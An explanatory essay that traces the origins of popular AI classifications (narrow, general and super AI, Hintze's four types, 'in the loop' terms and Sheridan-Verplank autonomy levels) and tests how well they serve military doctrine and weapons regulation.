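# How popular classifications of AI shape military doctrine and regulation

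## What is a folk classification of AI, and how can one be judged?

In June 2023, Lord Houghton of Richmond, a member of the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, suggested that weapons using narrow or general AI could be permissible under human control, but that weapons using super-intelligence could not (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

Folk classifications of AI divide systems into a handful of named classes. They are often used to introduce AI to newcomers, and they also appear in military journals, armed forces' official publications and legislation. A rule about AI needs categories to state which systems it covers. Its drafters may adopt categories they already know or create their own that merely look similar.

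A folk classification of AI is a way of sorting AI systems that spreads by repetition and has no agreed test for placing a system in a class. The phrase adapts the anthropological term "folk taxonomy", which refers to how people sort living things in everyday life, into groups such as shrubs, bugs, weeds or game animals. These systems follow local needs. For example, speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, grow beans as a major crop and have five words for what botanists count as one species. In a 1961 study, the anthropologist Charles Frake extended the idea to how people on Mindanao, in the Philippines, classify diseases.

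Folk categories can be very good. In *Can Community Members Identify Tropical Tree Species* (2016), Zhao, Brofeldt and colleagues sent villagers and professional botanists separately to the same 60 plots of mountain forest in Yunnan, China, which held 1,071 trees. Working without reference books, the villagers identified 95% of the trees to at least the genus, against 99% for the botanists, at a third of the cost. They identified fewer trees to the species (800, against 1,037 for the botanists), partly because they gave look-alike species a single name. The village had chosen people who knew the forest well, so the figures don't describe average villagers.

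The match is looser elsewhere. *Wild plant folk nomenclature of the Mongol herdsmen*, a study from Inner Mongolia, found that about 53% of the herders' plant names corresponded one to one with a scientific category. Two Indonesian studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed found no consistent match between local and scientific names. We therefore can't tell how accurate a scheme is from the label "folk", and have to compare it with a scientific one to find out.

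That comparison worked in Yunnan because the trees were there and the botanists had an independent way of identifying them. With AI, the systems may not exist, and there may be no independent way of identifying them. Unlike folk botany, several of the AI schemes have known authors, and some began in engineering research. "Folk" refers here to how the schemes spread, since people repeat the names of the classes but not any procedure for deciding which class a system belongs to.

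### Five common schemes

| Scheme | Classes | What separates the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, general and super scale | Narrow AI; general AI; superintelligence | How wide a range of tasks the machine can do, and how well compared with people |
| Four types of AI | Reactive machines; limited memory; theory of mind; self-awareness | What the machine can represent: the present, the recent past, other minds, itself |
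| Loop terms | Human in the loop; on the loop; out of the loop | What a person does before or during an attack |
| Levels of autonomy | Numbered steps, ten in the best-known version | How much of a task the machine does |
| Automated against autonomous | Automated; autonomous | Whether the system follows set instructions or chooses its own course |

On the narrow, general and super scale, narrow AI handles one task, general AI reaches human level across tasks, and superintelligence goes far beyond any human. Knowledge at Wharton, a US business school's publication, reported the writer Tim Urban's example of narrow AI, the music service Pandora, which can recommend a song but can't give dating advice.

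The four types come from Arend Hintze's *The four types of AI* (2016). It calls the chess computer Deep Blue a perfect example of a reactive machine, because Deep Blue used only the current board position. A self-driving car has limited memory, because it has to track other cars over time to measure their speed and direction. A machine with theory of mind would understand that other beings have thoughts and feelings that affect what they do. A self-aware machine could form a representation of itself.

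The loop terms concern weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on "killer robots", defines three types. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop is supervised by an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop needs no human input.

Levels of autonomy rank systems by how work is divided between human and machine. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop for engineers of spacecraft ground systems, reproduce the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, in which a human performs the entire task at level one. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for members of the UK Parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, describes the UK Ministry of Defence's five levels, which run from "human operated"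 to "highly autonomous".

The same briefing distinguishes automated from autonomous systems. An automated system performs specific tasks within limits that people have set. An autonomous system, as the British defence laboratory Dstl defines it, uses AI "to determine its own course of action" and can respond to situations that nobody programmed in advance. This is not an agreed definition. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) warned readers to take particular care with both words because their meanings differ considerably between countries and between manufacturers.

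These vocabularies overlap but do not match. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its loop terms with those of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive uses "autonomous weapon system" for weapons with a human either on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch called a supervised weapon "fully autonomous" only if the supervision was too limited to be meaningful. Two people can therefore correctly describe the same missile battery in different terms and think they disagree.

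### Machines, targets and law

Much of today's AI relies on machine learning, in which an algorithm builds a model from data and improves with experience, without a programmer writing out every rule. This roughly follows a Brookings Institution glossary (2024) that American experts compiled for talks with Chinese counterparts. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of actions to reach a given goal, for example by searching the web, running code or operating other software. Agents now usually have a general-purpose model at their core.

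The glossary adopts the US directive's definition of autonomous weapons, which covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. This is a functional definition, based on what the weapon does without a person, and a quite simple machine can meet it. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, to the same Lords committee, quotes a cognitive definition, one based on a mental quality, from British doctrine that the ministry has since withdrawn. Under that definition, a fully autonomous weapon had to "understand higher-level intent".

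A weapon's critical functions are selecting and attacking targets, as distinct from navigation and other tasks. They are part of a longer process called the targeting cycle. Staff first study possible targets and decide what effect they want. Then a person or machine detects and locates a particular target and confirms what it is. Before the attack, a check that the Brookings glossary calls validation confirms that the target still serves the commander's objectives and that striking it complies with the law of war and the force's rules of engagement. Afterwards, staff assess the result. Unarmed software can take over parts of this work. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology noted that unarmed decision-support tools may play a key part in identifying targets, and so raise many of the same ethical issues as armed systems.

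International humanitarian law, also called the law of war or of armed conflict, applies to attacks made with any technology. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and military necessity limits force to what a legitimate military aim requires. "Artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" are not terms of this law, as the lawyer Tsvetelina Van Benthem told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee. Since 2014, states have discussed whether autonomous weapons need their own rules under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2019 the talks produced non-binding guiding principles.

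How much a definition matters depends on the kind of document it appears in. An officer's article in a defence journal gives that officer's opinion and commits nobody else. Doctrine is a force's official statement of how it fights and what its terms mean. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm (JDP 0-01.1)* provides endorsed definitions, but the ministry's order of precedence puts the *Concise Oxford English Dictionary* first, NATO's terminology database next and the supplement last. Doctrine notes rank lower than endorsed doctrine. They go through less rigorous staff review, as a reviewer in the Royal Air Force's Airpower Review explained, and often serve to start a debate. Doctrine can also lapse. The ministry's page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* marks it as withdrawn and directs readers to a broader publication on air power.

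A vague class can do the most harm in a statute, because a statute binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it, and courts have to decide what its words mean. A parliamentary committee, by contrast, can only make recommendations. The Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, according to the UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, a summary of the committee's report. The ministry had no such definition and was wary of one because a narrow wording could quickly go out of date.

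### Four tests

Teachers can use a rough classification of AI without much harm, but one that decides which rules apply to a weapon has to meet a higher standard. Four questions help to judge whether it does.

One test of a classification is whether two assessors would place the same system in the same class. If they wouldn't, a rule based on it will apply differently depending on who does the assessing. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides the best direct evidence. Aiken gave 361 Americans, recruited online, short descriptions of real AI systems and one of four classification frameworks, and they made 1,831 classifications in total. She counted a result as consistent when at least 65% of people chose the same level, and as accurate when at least 65% chose the level that experts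 had chosen. People struggled most with autonomy. At best, a quarter of the systems received an autonomy level that was both consistent and accurate. People did better on impact, meaning the harm a system could do. With one framework, five of eight systems got a consistent impact level, but only two got a consistent autonomy level.

Aiken found that people agreed more when the labels described what a system does by itself ("action", "decision", "perception") than when they had to choose between "high", "medium" and "low". The labels may not account for the whole difference, because the high-to-low version also had longer definitions and an extra option for no autonomy. The participants were members of the public, not officers or weapons lawyers, and had only brief descriptions to go on. But Aiken's own experts also disagreed on some classifications, and the Parliamentary Office of Science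 and Technology reported that experts dispute where to place some military systems. One difficulty is that a single weapon may have several operating modes, each needing a different amount of human input.

A second test is whether the classes cover the systems that exist. A scheme fails if it has no place for a real system, or if most of its distinctions are between machines nobody has built. Hintze presented theory of mind and self-awareness as future stages, which left every machine of 2016 to share the other two classes. The British definition had a similar problem because it required an understanding of intent. Watts endorsed the criticism that this set a very high and possibly unattainable bar, and rules for a class that no weapon can enter don't limit any weapon. An empty class is acceptable, however, if the drafters know it is empty and mean it to be. Human Rights Watch accepted in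 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and for that reason wanted states to ban them before anyone had them.

The next question is what membership in a category predicts, and whether that matters for the rule. Philosophers have long debated what makes a category good, and much of the debate concerns inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives the example of gold. A chemist who knows that a sample is gold can infer that it will dissolve in mercury and resist most acids. The category "footwear under $100" supports hardly any inferences about the shoes. A category can be informative even if its members don't share an inner structure. Jaguars, rattlesnakes and storks have very different bodies, but all of them are predators, and biologists explain a good deal with that category.

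The functional definition of an autonomous weapon creates a category of this sort. A naval gun with decades-old software and a new drone with a neural network can both fall under it. A lawyer who knows that a weapon belongs to the category knows that no person needs to step in between activation and attack, but not how reliably the weapon distinguishes a tank from a bus, so a rule about accuracy needs some other category. Similarly, in one of Aiken's frameworks, a missile defence system and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, both count as highly autonomous, and only the separate rating for impact distinguishes them. The right way of sorting also depends on the purpose, so a scheme that suits a procurement office may not help a court. Biologists group organisms by ancestry for some questions and by what they eat for others, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the related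 point that some categories are more useful to some communities than to others.

Finally, a classification can be judged by whether anyone can check which class a system belongs to before it does harm. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions provides for legal reviews of new weapons, and Human Rights Watch argued that states should begin them at the earliest stages of development. A reviewer at that point has designs, specifications and perhaps some trials. Those may well be enough to establish whether a weapon can fire without a further command, but it is harder to establish whether a supervisor will really supervise it. Human Rights Watch cited a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who favoured autonomous weapons but warned that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Whether that happens may depend on how many targets appear in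 a minute and how tired the crew is. Sometimes a weapon's class is uncertain even after it has been used. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology found that reports of autonomous weapons in combat were highly contested, partly because it was uncertain which mode the weapons had been in.

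## Where did the narrow, general and super scale and the four types of AI come from?

Both schemes became widely known through popular articles. Tim Urban set out the narrow, general and super scale in a January 2015 blog post. He put it together from older terms, some of which began in a philosophical dispute about whether computers can think. Arend Hintze published the four types in November 2016 and cited no earlier version of the scheme.

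### Strong AI as a claim about minds

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle used "weak" and "strong" AI to name two views about computers and the study of the mind. On the weak view, the computer is a powerful tool that helps psychologists state and test their hypotheses more rigorously. On the strong view, a computer with the right program really is a mind. It understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI and wrote the paper to refute strong AI.

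Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate it, but the program could infer that he didn't, because it held general information about restaurants. Searle imagined doing the program's job himself, locked in a room and knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in a story and questions in Chinese, with English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. He concluded that a computer following the same rules understands no more than he does.

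Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's answer succeeds.

Weak and strong AI, in this sense, are views about machines rather than kinds of machine. Supporters of the two views could agree about everything Schank's program did and disagree only about whether it understood. Searle also held that two systems could both pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to be mistaken for a human in typed conversation, even though only one understood anything. If he was right, an assessor can't tell from a machine's performance whether it has a mind.

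### Narrow and general AI

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about war, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. It warned that self-replicating factories could set off an arms race, and that advanced AI could fully automate them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces Gubrud's definition. The definition covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. A machine could meet the last condition by doing the work, even if Searle's Chinese room argument is right that running a program is not enough for understanding.

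Few AI researchers seem to have noticed Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalled that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were struggling to find a title for a book they were editing about AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits the term to Goertzel, Legg and a third contributor to the book, Peter Voss. According to Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the book and a conference series that began in 2006 gradually popularized the term among researchers.

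Goertzel had considered the term "strong AI" but rejected it, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to people who had built systems such as Deep Blue, which was strong at chess. "Strong AI" also already had a meaning in philosophy. In trying to keep the two meanings apart, Goertzel described the philosophical one as Searle's hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume it has one. But Searle was the best-known opponent of that view and had described strong AI in order to attack it.

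The inventor Ray Kurzweil kept "strong AI" and gave it a new opposite, "narrow AI". In an August 2005 essay for Forbes, quoted in Treder's *Advanced Human Intelligence* (2005), he defined narrow AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks", and strong AI as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. His examples of narrow AI included programs that diagnose heart disease, land aeroplanes and guide autonomous weapons. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) credits Kurzweil with introducing "narrow AI" in 2005 to distinguish it from AGI. Both the purpose and the date are doubtful, because the essay contrasts narrow AI with strong AI, and Goertzel remembered Kurzweil already using that pair when the book needed a title.

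Kurzweil's definitions turned a question about minds into one about abilities. Searle had used "strong AI" for a thesis about what a programmed computer is, but Kurzweil used it for a machine that could do everything people can do. Someone could accept that such a machine existed and still agree with Searle that it understood nothing. Kurzweil's definitions also replaced weak AI, a cautious view that anyone might hold about any program, with narrow AI, a class of programs.

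### Superintelligence

The highest class, superintelligence, came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in almost every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. It could be a digital computer, a group of connected computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory. In the revised text, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) added that the definition leaves open whether the superintelligence is conscious, which is the kind of question Searle had put first. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they aren't single intellects and do worse than one person at some things, such as holding a conversation in real time.

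Most of the paper is about when such an intellect might arrive, so Bostrom needed an estimate of the human brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, about 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 100,000 trillion operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 100 trillion by comparing the human retina with computer vision. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) gives Kurzweil's estimate as 10,000 trillion calculations a second, which he expected computers to reach by 2020.

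Estimates like these place computers and the human brain on a single scale, where a computer can be behind the brain, level with it or ahead. They measure only hardware. Bostrom treated software as a separate problem, and Kurzweil acknowledged that the argument had moved on to algorithms. Still, a published number makes it much easier to think of intelligence as a single quantity.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought together ideas from many of his earlier papers and introduced them to a far wider public. Urban's post followed within months.

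### Urban's three calibers

In *The artificial intelligence revolution*, posted on his blog Wait But Why on 22 January 2015, Urban (2015) wrote that the categories of AI that mattered were based on an AI's "caliber". He named three: artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which ranges from slightly smarter than a human to trillions of times smarter.

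Urban quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and credited him. To explain general intelligence, he quoted the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, whose definition includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. His definition of narrow AI matches Kurzweil's from 2005 almost word for word, except that it ends "or efficiency at a specific thing". He didn't credit Kurzweil for this sentence, but he almost certainly borrowed it, since he discussed Kurzweil elsewhere in the post.

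Urban also mentioned that people sometimes call ANI "weak AI" and AGI "strong AI". Searle's terms became alternative names for two steps on a scale unrelated to his question. The definition that Urban quoted did not include Bostrom's remark about consciousness.

AI systems differ in at least two respects, how general their intelligence is and how great it is, but the word "caliber" suggests only one. Goertzel had distinguished the two in 2011, when he mentioned a formal definition he had presented a year earlier that separated them. A chess program that beats the world champion is superhuman at chess and useless at everything else. Urban put such programs in his lowest caliber, so his scale sorts machines by generality at the bottom and by degree of intelligence at the top, where all of them are general.

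Urban called the AI revolution "the road from ANI, through AGI, to ASI". Gubrud and Bostrom had each defined one kind of future machine, but Urban presented the classes as stages that the technology passes through in order. A reader who accepts his classification therefore also accepts a rough forecast of how AI will develop.

The post spread quickly. Within two weeks, Jason Kottke (2015) recommended it on his widely read blog in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, and BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI, later listed it as course material. Other people's versions often presented the classes as settled science. Knowledge at Wharton's article on a talk by Urban attributed the label ANI to "experts", and a primer from Brown University attributes it to "scientists". Like Urban, the primer tells readers who are picturing a robot to think of AI as the robot's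 brain, although two writers could easily have come up with that image independently. The Open University's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Types* teaches students that narrow, general and super intelligence are the "three main types" of AI. *From ANI to AGI and ASI*, a post on a Springer Nature site for researchers, calls them "three major stages".

Some writers, however, bring consciousness and other mental properties back into the definition of AGI. *The Language Labyrinth* (2023), which criticises careless terminology in discussions of AI, treats strong AI and AGI as the same thing and includes consciousness, intentions and maybe emotions in it. A survey, *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), says that AGI is "fundamentally different from Strong AI", yet its account of general intelligence includes a degree of self-awareness. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*,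 from Marine Corps University Press, uses superintelligence, AGI and strong AI interchangeably. Readers therefore have to work out from the context whether "strong AI" means a conscious machine, a versatile one or one that surpasses people at everything.

### Hintze's reply to the White House

Hintze wrote his article in response to a 2016 White House report on AI. The report predicted that machines would outperform people at more and more tasks, but probably wouldn't show broad, human-level intelligence within 20 years. Hintze, then an assistant professor of integrative biology and computer science at Michigan State University, thought this scepticism appropriate. But he objected that the report dealt almost entirely with machine learning and deep learning, which he called "the boring kind of AI". He studied how evolution can help to develop AI systems and how computer models can help to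 explain the evolution of human intelligence, a field the report had dismissed in half a sentence.

Hintze used the four types to argue that the mainstream tools lacked representation, an internal model of the world that sentient machines would need. Reactive machines have no such model, or only a very limited one. His examples included Deep Blue and AlphaGo, Google's Go program. AlphaGo evaluated the game with a neural network, a more sophisticated method than Deep Blue's but just as hard to apply to anything else. He added that reactive machines always behave the same way in the same situation, which is good in a car but bad in a machine that is supposed to engage with the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that engineers should build only reactive machines, because people are bad at programming accurate models of the world. Hintze agreed that people are bad at this, but he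 hoped to let machines evolve their own models instead.

His example of limited memory was a self-driving car, which adds its observations of other cars to a built-in model of lane markings, traffic lights and curves in the road. The car keeps these observations only briefly and does not learn from them as a human driver would.

Hintze remarked that he might stop at this point and draw a single line between the machines we have and the machines we will build. He continued in order to specify what future machines would have to represent, first other minds and then themselves. He illustrated self-awareness with the difference between "I want that item" and "I know I want that item". He equated self-awareness with consciousness, so his highest class requires consciousness, a condition Bostrom had deliberately left out of superintelligence.

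The article works best as an argument for a research programme. Hintze wanted researchers to overcome the boundaries between the types, and presented his evolutionary methods as a way to start. He thought self-aware machines were probably far off, and ended by urging work on memory, learning and decisions based on past experience, partly because it would help explain human intelligence. He offered no way to test whether a machine had a model of itself, which his argument didn't require, but anyone who uses the four types to sort real systems needs such a test.

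### How the four types changed in retelling

The article first appeared in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, and other sites republished it in full. Robohub's *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016) credited The Conversation and named Hintze as the author. The World Economic Forum also kept his name and text but changed the title to "The four types of AI: what you need to know". Its caption for a photograph of Honda's Asimo robot reads "There are essentially four types of artificial intelligence." Readers who saw only the title and caption would have taken the four types for basic facts about the technology.

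The business writer Bernard Marr (2021), in *Understanding the 4 Types of Artificial intelligence*, introduced the four types with the words "According to the current system of classification" and didn't mention Hintze. His text clearly derives from Hintze's, perhaps through other retellings. It also uses the examples of Deep Blue and of cars that observe other cars' "speed and direction". Hintze had illustrated theory of mind with the way we assume that a driver who honks at us is angry. In Marr's version, a self-aware machine infers that it feels angry because someone cut it off in traffic.

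Marr also changed what the classes cover. He added spam filters and Netflix's recommendations to the reactive class. He wrote that limited memory AI "learns from the past and builds experiential knowledge". Hintze had denied almost exactly this about self-driving cars, and Marr went on to repeat Hintze's point that the cars don't keep what they observe. Nearly all modern AI learns from data before anyone uses it, so if that counts as memory, the limited memory class includes most current systems. Marr did call it the most widely used kind of AI.

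Marr treated theory of mind as a goal that AI was close to reaching. His evidence was Kismet, a robot head that could recognise emotional signals in human faces and reproduce them on its own face, and Sophia, a humanoid robot that responds to people with facial expressions. Hintze's definition requires an understanding of what other beings think and feel, and a machine could copy a smile without it. Marr ended by wondering whether a super-intelligent AI might one day form a fifth type, which came close to combining Hintze's scheme with Urban's.

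The economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) combined the scale with the four types in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, which examines how AI could make financial crises more likely and how the authorities should respond. In the June 2024 version, they warn that experts disagree about how to classify AI, and then, "at the risk of oversimplification", present four types. The first three keep Hintze's names and order. The fourth is artificial general intelligence, which would learn new things without human trainers and perform any intellectual task that people can. They cite no source for the scheme, so it is unclear whether they replaced Hintze's self-aware type themselves or took the change from someone else.

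Like Kurzweil's redefinition of strong AI, this substitution turns a class of conscious machines into a class of versatile ones. Danielsson and Uthemann also used the classes to argue about policy. They put ChatGPT under limited memory, reasoning that it predicts the next word from the content it is working with. An AI with theory of mind, they thought, could explain its decisions to officials, anticipate their reactions and put policy choices in context, and would be invaluable in resolving a crisis. They wrote that the AI of the time couldn't provide that context. A central bank could test this by giving a current model the papers from a past crisis, and the result would be more useful to the bank than knowing which of the four types the model belongs to.

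Limited memory AI has since gained its own online encyclopedia entry. In May 2026, most of the entry's ten references were explanatory pages by companies, including IBM, Lenovo and Microsoft, and none was to Hintze. The entry listed recommendation systems as an example of limited memory, although Marr and the two economists had classed them as reactive. It also said that most modern AI belongs to the limited memory class, a statement an editor had marked as needing a citation.

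### What researchers use

AI researchers do use the narrow, general and super scale. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, divide AI into narrow (or weak), general and superintelligent "on the basis of task scope and performance", and cite three recent publications for the division. In their version, general AI combines multiple tasks at around the average human level, and superintelligence also improves itself autonomously, which Bostrom's definition doesn't require. The prospect of superintelligence is one of their reasons for concern, but they define the AI they oppose by a separate three-level ranking of autonomy. Fully autonomous AI lacks responsible human oversight and is at the top level, where a system can develop its own objectives. They consider autonomous weapons without that oversight an existential threat even at the second level, where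 a system can only adapt to changes in its environment. A system could in principle reach either level without being superintelligent.

There is much less evidence of AI researchers working with the four types. Adewumi and colleagues use textbook categories to classify agents. The simplest agent follows fixed rules and only reacts, like a thermostat, and the next keeps an internal model to track its surroundings. These two look much like Hintze's reactive and limited memory machines. The remaining categories are agents that plan towards goals, agents that weigh up benefits and agents that improve through experience. The list doesn't include consciousness. The researchers mention theory of mind elsewhere in their paper, as a psychological theory of how agents represent each other's beliefs and desires.

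"AGI" is now a common term in the field, but researchers and companies define it in incompatible ways. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* compares this with a December 2024 press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, whether a system counts as AGI could depend on how it is priced. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel, who popularized the term, acknowledged that it has no broadly accepted precise definition.

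Some researchers have tried to measure general intelligence. Fortune (2026) described a framework by a team that included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, taken from a well-tested psychological model of human abilities, and gives each AI model an overall score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025 and since overtaken by much stronger models, scored 57%. Two assessors who ran the same tests should get similar scores, which Urban's calibers can't ensure, but somebody still has to decide which score counts as general intelligence. The essay *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges this and describes its own categories of AI as points along continuous spectra.

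## Where did levels of autonomy and the human "in the loop" come from?

Engineers first used levels of autonomy and terms such as "in the loop" to describe how a person and a machine divided a particular task at a particular moment. Military planners, campaigners and ministries later applied them to whole weapons, often without specifying the task or the moment.

### Ten levels for working under the sea

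In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed how people could remotely control underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, to search the seabed, recover objects and handle equipment. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's research, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory that was developing its own underwater arm.

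In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and commercial divers were dying in the North Sea at a high rate. But nobody could build a robot that would do an unfamiliar repair by itself. Engineers compromised with "supervisory control", in which a computer handles short stretches of a job while a person plans the work, watches and takes over when necessary.

A student in the same laboratory was building a system of this kind. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut and entered a string of commands. The arm then gripped the nut, turned it 180 degrees and pulled. Resistance above a set force meant the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and started again. The operator could interrupt at any time by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick. Control could therefore pass between person and computer several times before the nut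 came off.

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe ways of dividing such work:

| Level | What the person and the computer do |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes the whole decision and hands over only its execution |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out |
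| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer also determines whether to do the job at all |

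The levels are ranked in order, but the steps between them vary widely in size. At level five the system acts only if the operator agrees, but at level six it acts unless the operator stops it, so a weapon could attack without the operator's approval. Levels seven, eight and nine differ only in what the operator is told afterwards.

### What one number hides

The ten levels mostly describe who chooses an action, and barely cover who collected or interpreted the information behind the choice. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addressed this by separating four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own range, from fully manual to fully automatic.

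Consider an imaginary drone that flies itself but fires only when a person chooses a target and pulls the trigger. An engineer might rate it like this, with 1 for fully manual and 10 for fully automatic:

| Function | Flying the route | Attacking a target |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 9 | 8 |
| Analysing it | 9 | 6 |
| Deciding | 8 | 1 |
| Acting | 10 | 1 |

The first drone averages 9 for flying, 4 for attacking and 6.5 overall. The second drone has the same ratings with the two columns swapped, so it needs a pilot to steer it but chooses targets and fires by itself. Its overall average is also 6.5, and its highest and lowest ratings match the first drone's. A commander or lawyer who sees only the overall figure can't tell which drone fires without a person.

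Giving attack more weight than flight would give the drones different scores. But whoever set the weights would be making the most important judgement, and the final number would not show it. Even the separate rating for deciding to attack can mislead. The first drone scores 1 on that rating, yet its software does much of the searching and analysis, so the person chooses from what the software has found. If the software has labelled a bus as a tank, the person may still kill the passengers, even though the decision to attack is fully manual.

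Real drones have also been more autonomous in some functions than in others. In 2022 the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology described the MQ-9 Reaper as the only armed drone in British service capable of autonomous flight. It also found that, apart from in a few contested reports, militaries did not let uncrewed offensive weapons fire without human authorisation.

### Military ladders and the case against them

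American military engineers developed several scales of autonomy in the 2000s. In 2003 a working group began to define autonomy levels for unmanned vehicles, with the Army's Future Combat Systems programme as its first customer. According to RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, the group's scheme, ALFUS, has three dimensions: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from humans. This improved on counting delegated tasks, since driving alone across an empty desert is easier than driving alone through a city. But ALFUS was also a model for combining different test results into an autonomy level, which brings back the problem of the two drones.

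The Pentagon's drone roadmaps used ten "autonomous control levels", which ran from remotely guided aircraft to fully autonomous swarms. A swarm could reach the highest level without being sentient, but journalists could easily make a forecast about autonomy sound like one about minds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005) reported that the Pentagon's newest roadmap forecast aircraft that would in some cases be "near-sentient robots".

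The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The board independently advises the US defence secretary, and its reports don't commit the department. Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels, and found that most attempts to turn the ideas of the 1970s into development plans seemed to rely on "popularizations" of Sheridan's early work. The task force believed that Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how people and machines interact at a given time in a mission. Later readers took the levels for stages of development, and assumed that a vehicle stays at one level and that each level is harder to build than the one below. The task force described the early work as done for NASA, although the Navy had sponsored Sheridan's undersea research.

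The task force's main technical objection was that a mission involves many functions, some running at the same time, and people and computers may divide each one differently. A vehicle can therefore be at several levels at once. The task force also thought the levels led engineers to concentrate on the computer and neglect the people working with it. Teams added whatever functions the next level required, but not the displays that would have shown a crew whether the machine was still following instructions. The resulting systems handled unexpected situations poorly and needed extra staff to compensate.

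The task force proposed that, instead of using levels, designers examine a system from three angles, including rank and mission phase. They would list the work at each rank, from the operator who steers a vehicle and points its sensors to the commander who assigns dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets, and decide which parts to give to a computer. They would do the same for each phase of the mission, because a drone might take off automatically and follow a planned route but need a person when the plan fails.

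The third angle was the trade-offs a new automatic function would create elsewhere in the system. The task force listed five, such as the one between performing perfectly in expected conditions and adapting to unexpected ones. Its example was drone operations, where a rating of the aircraft's autonomy would not have shown how many staff were needed. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol.

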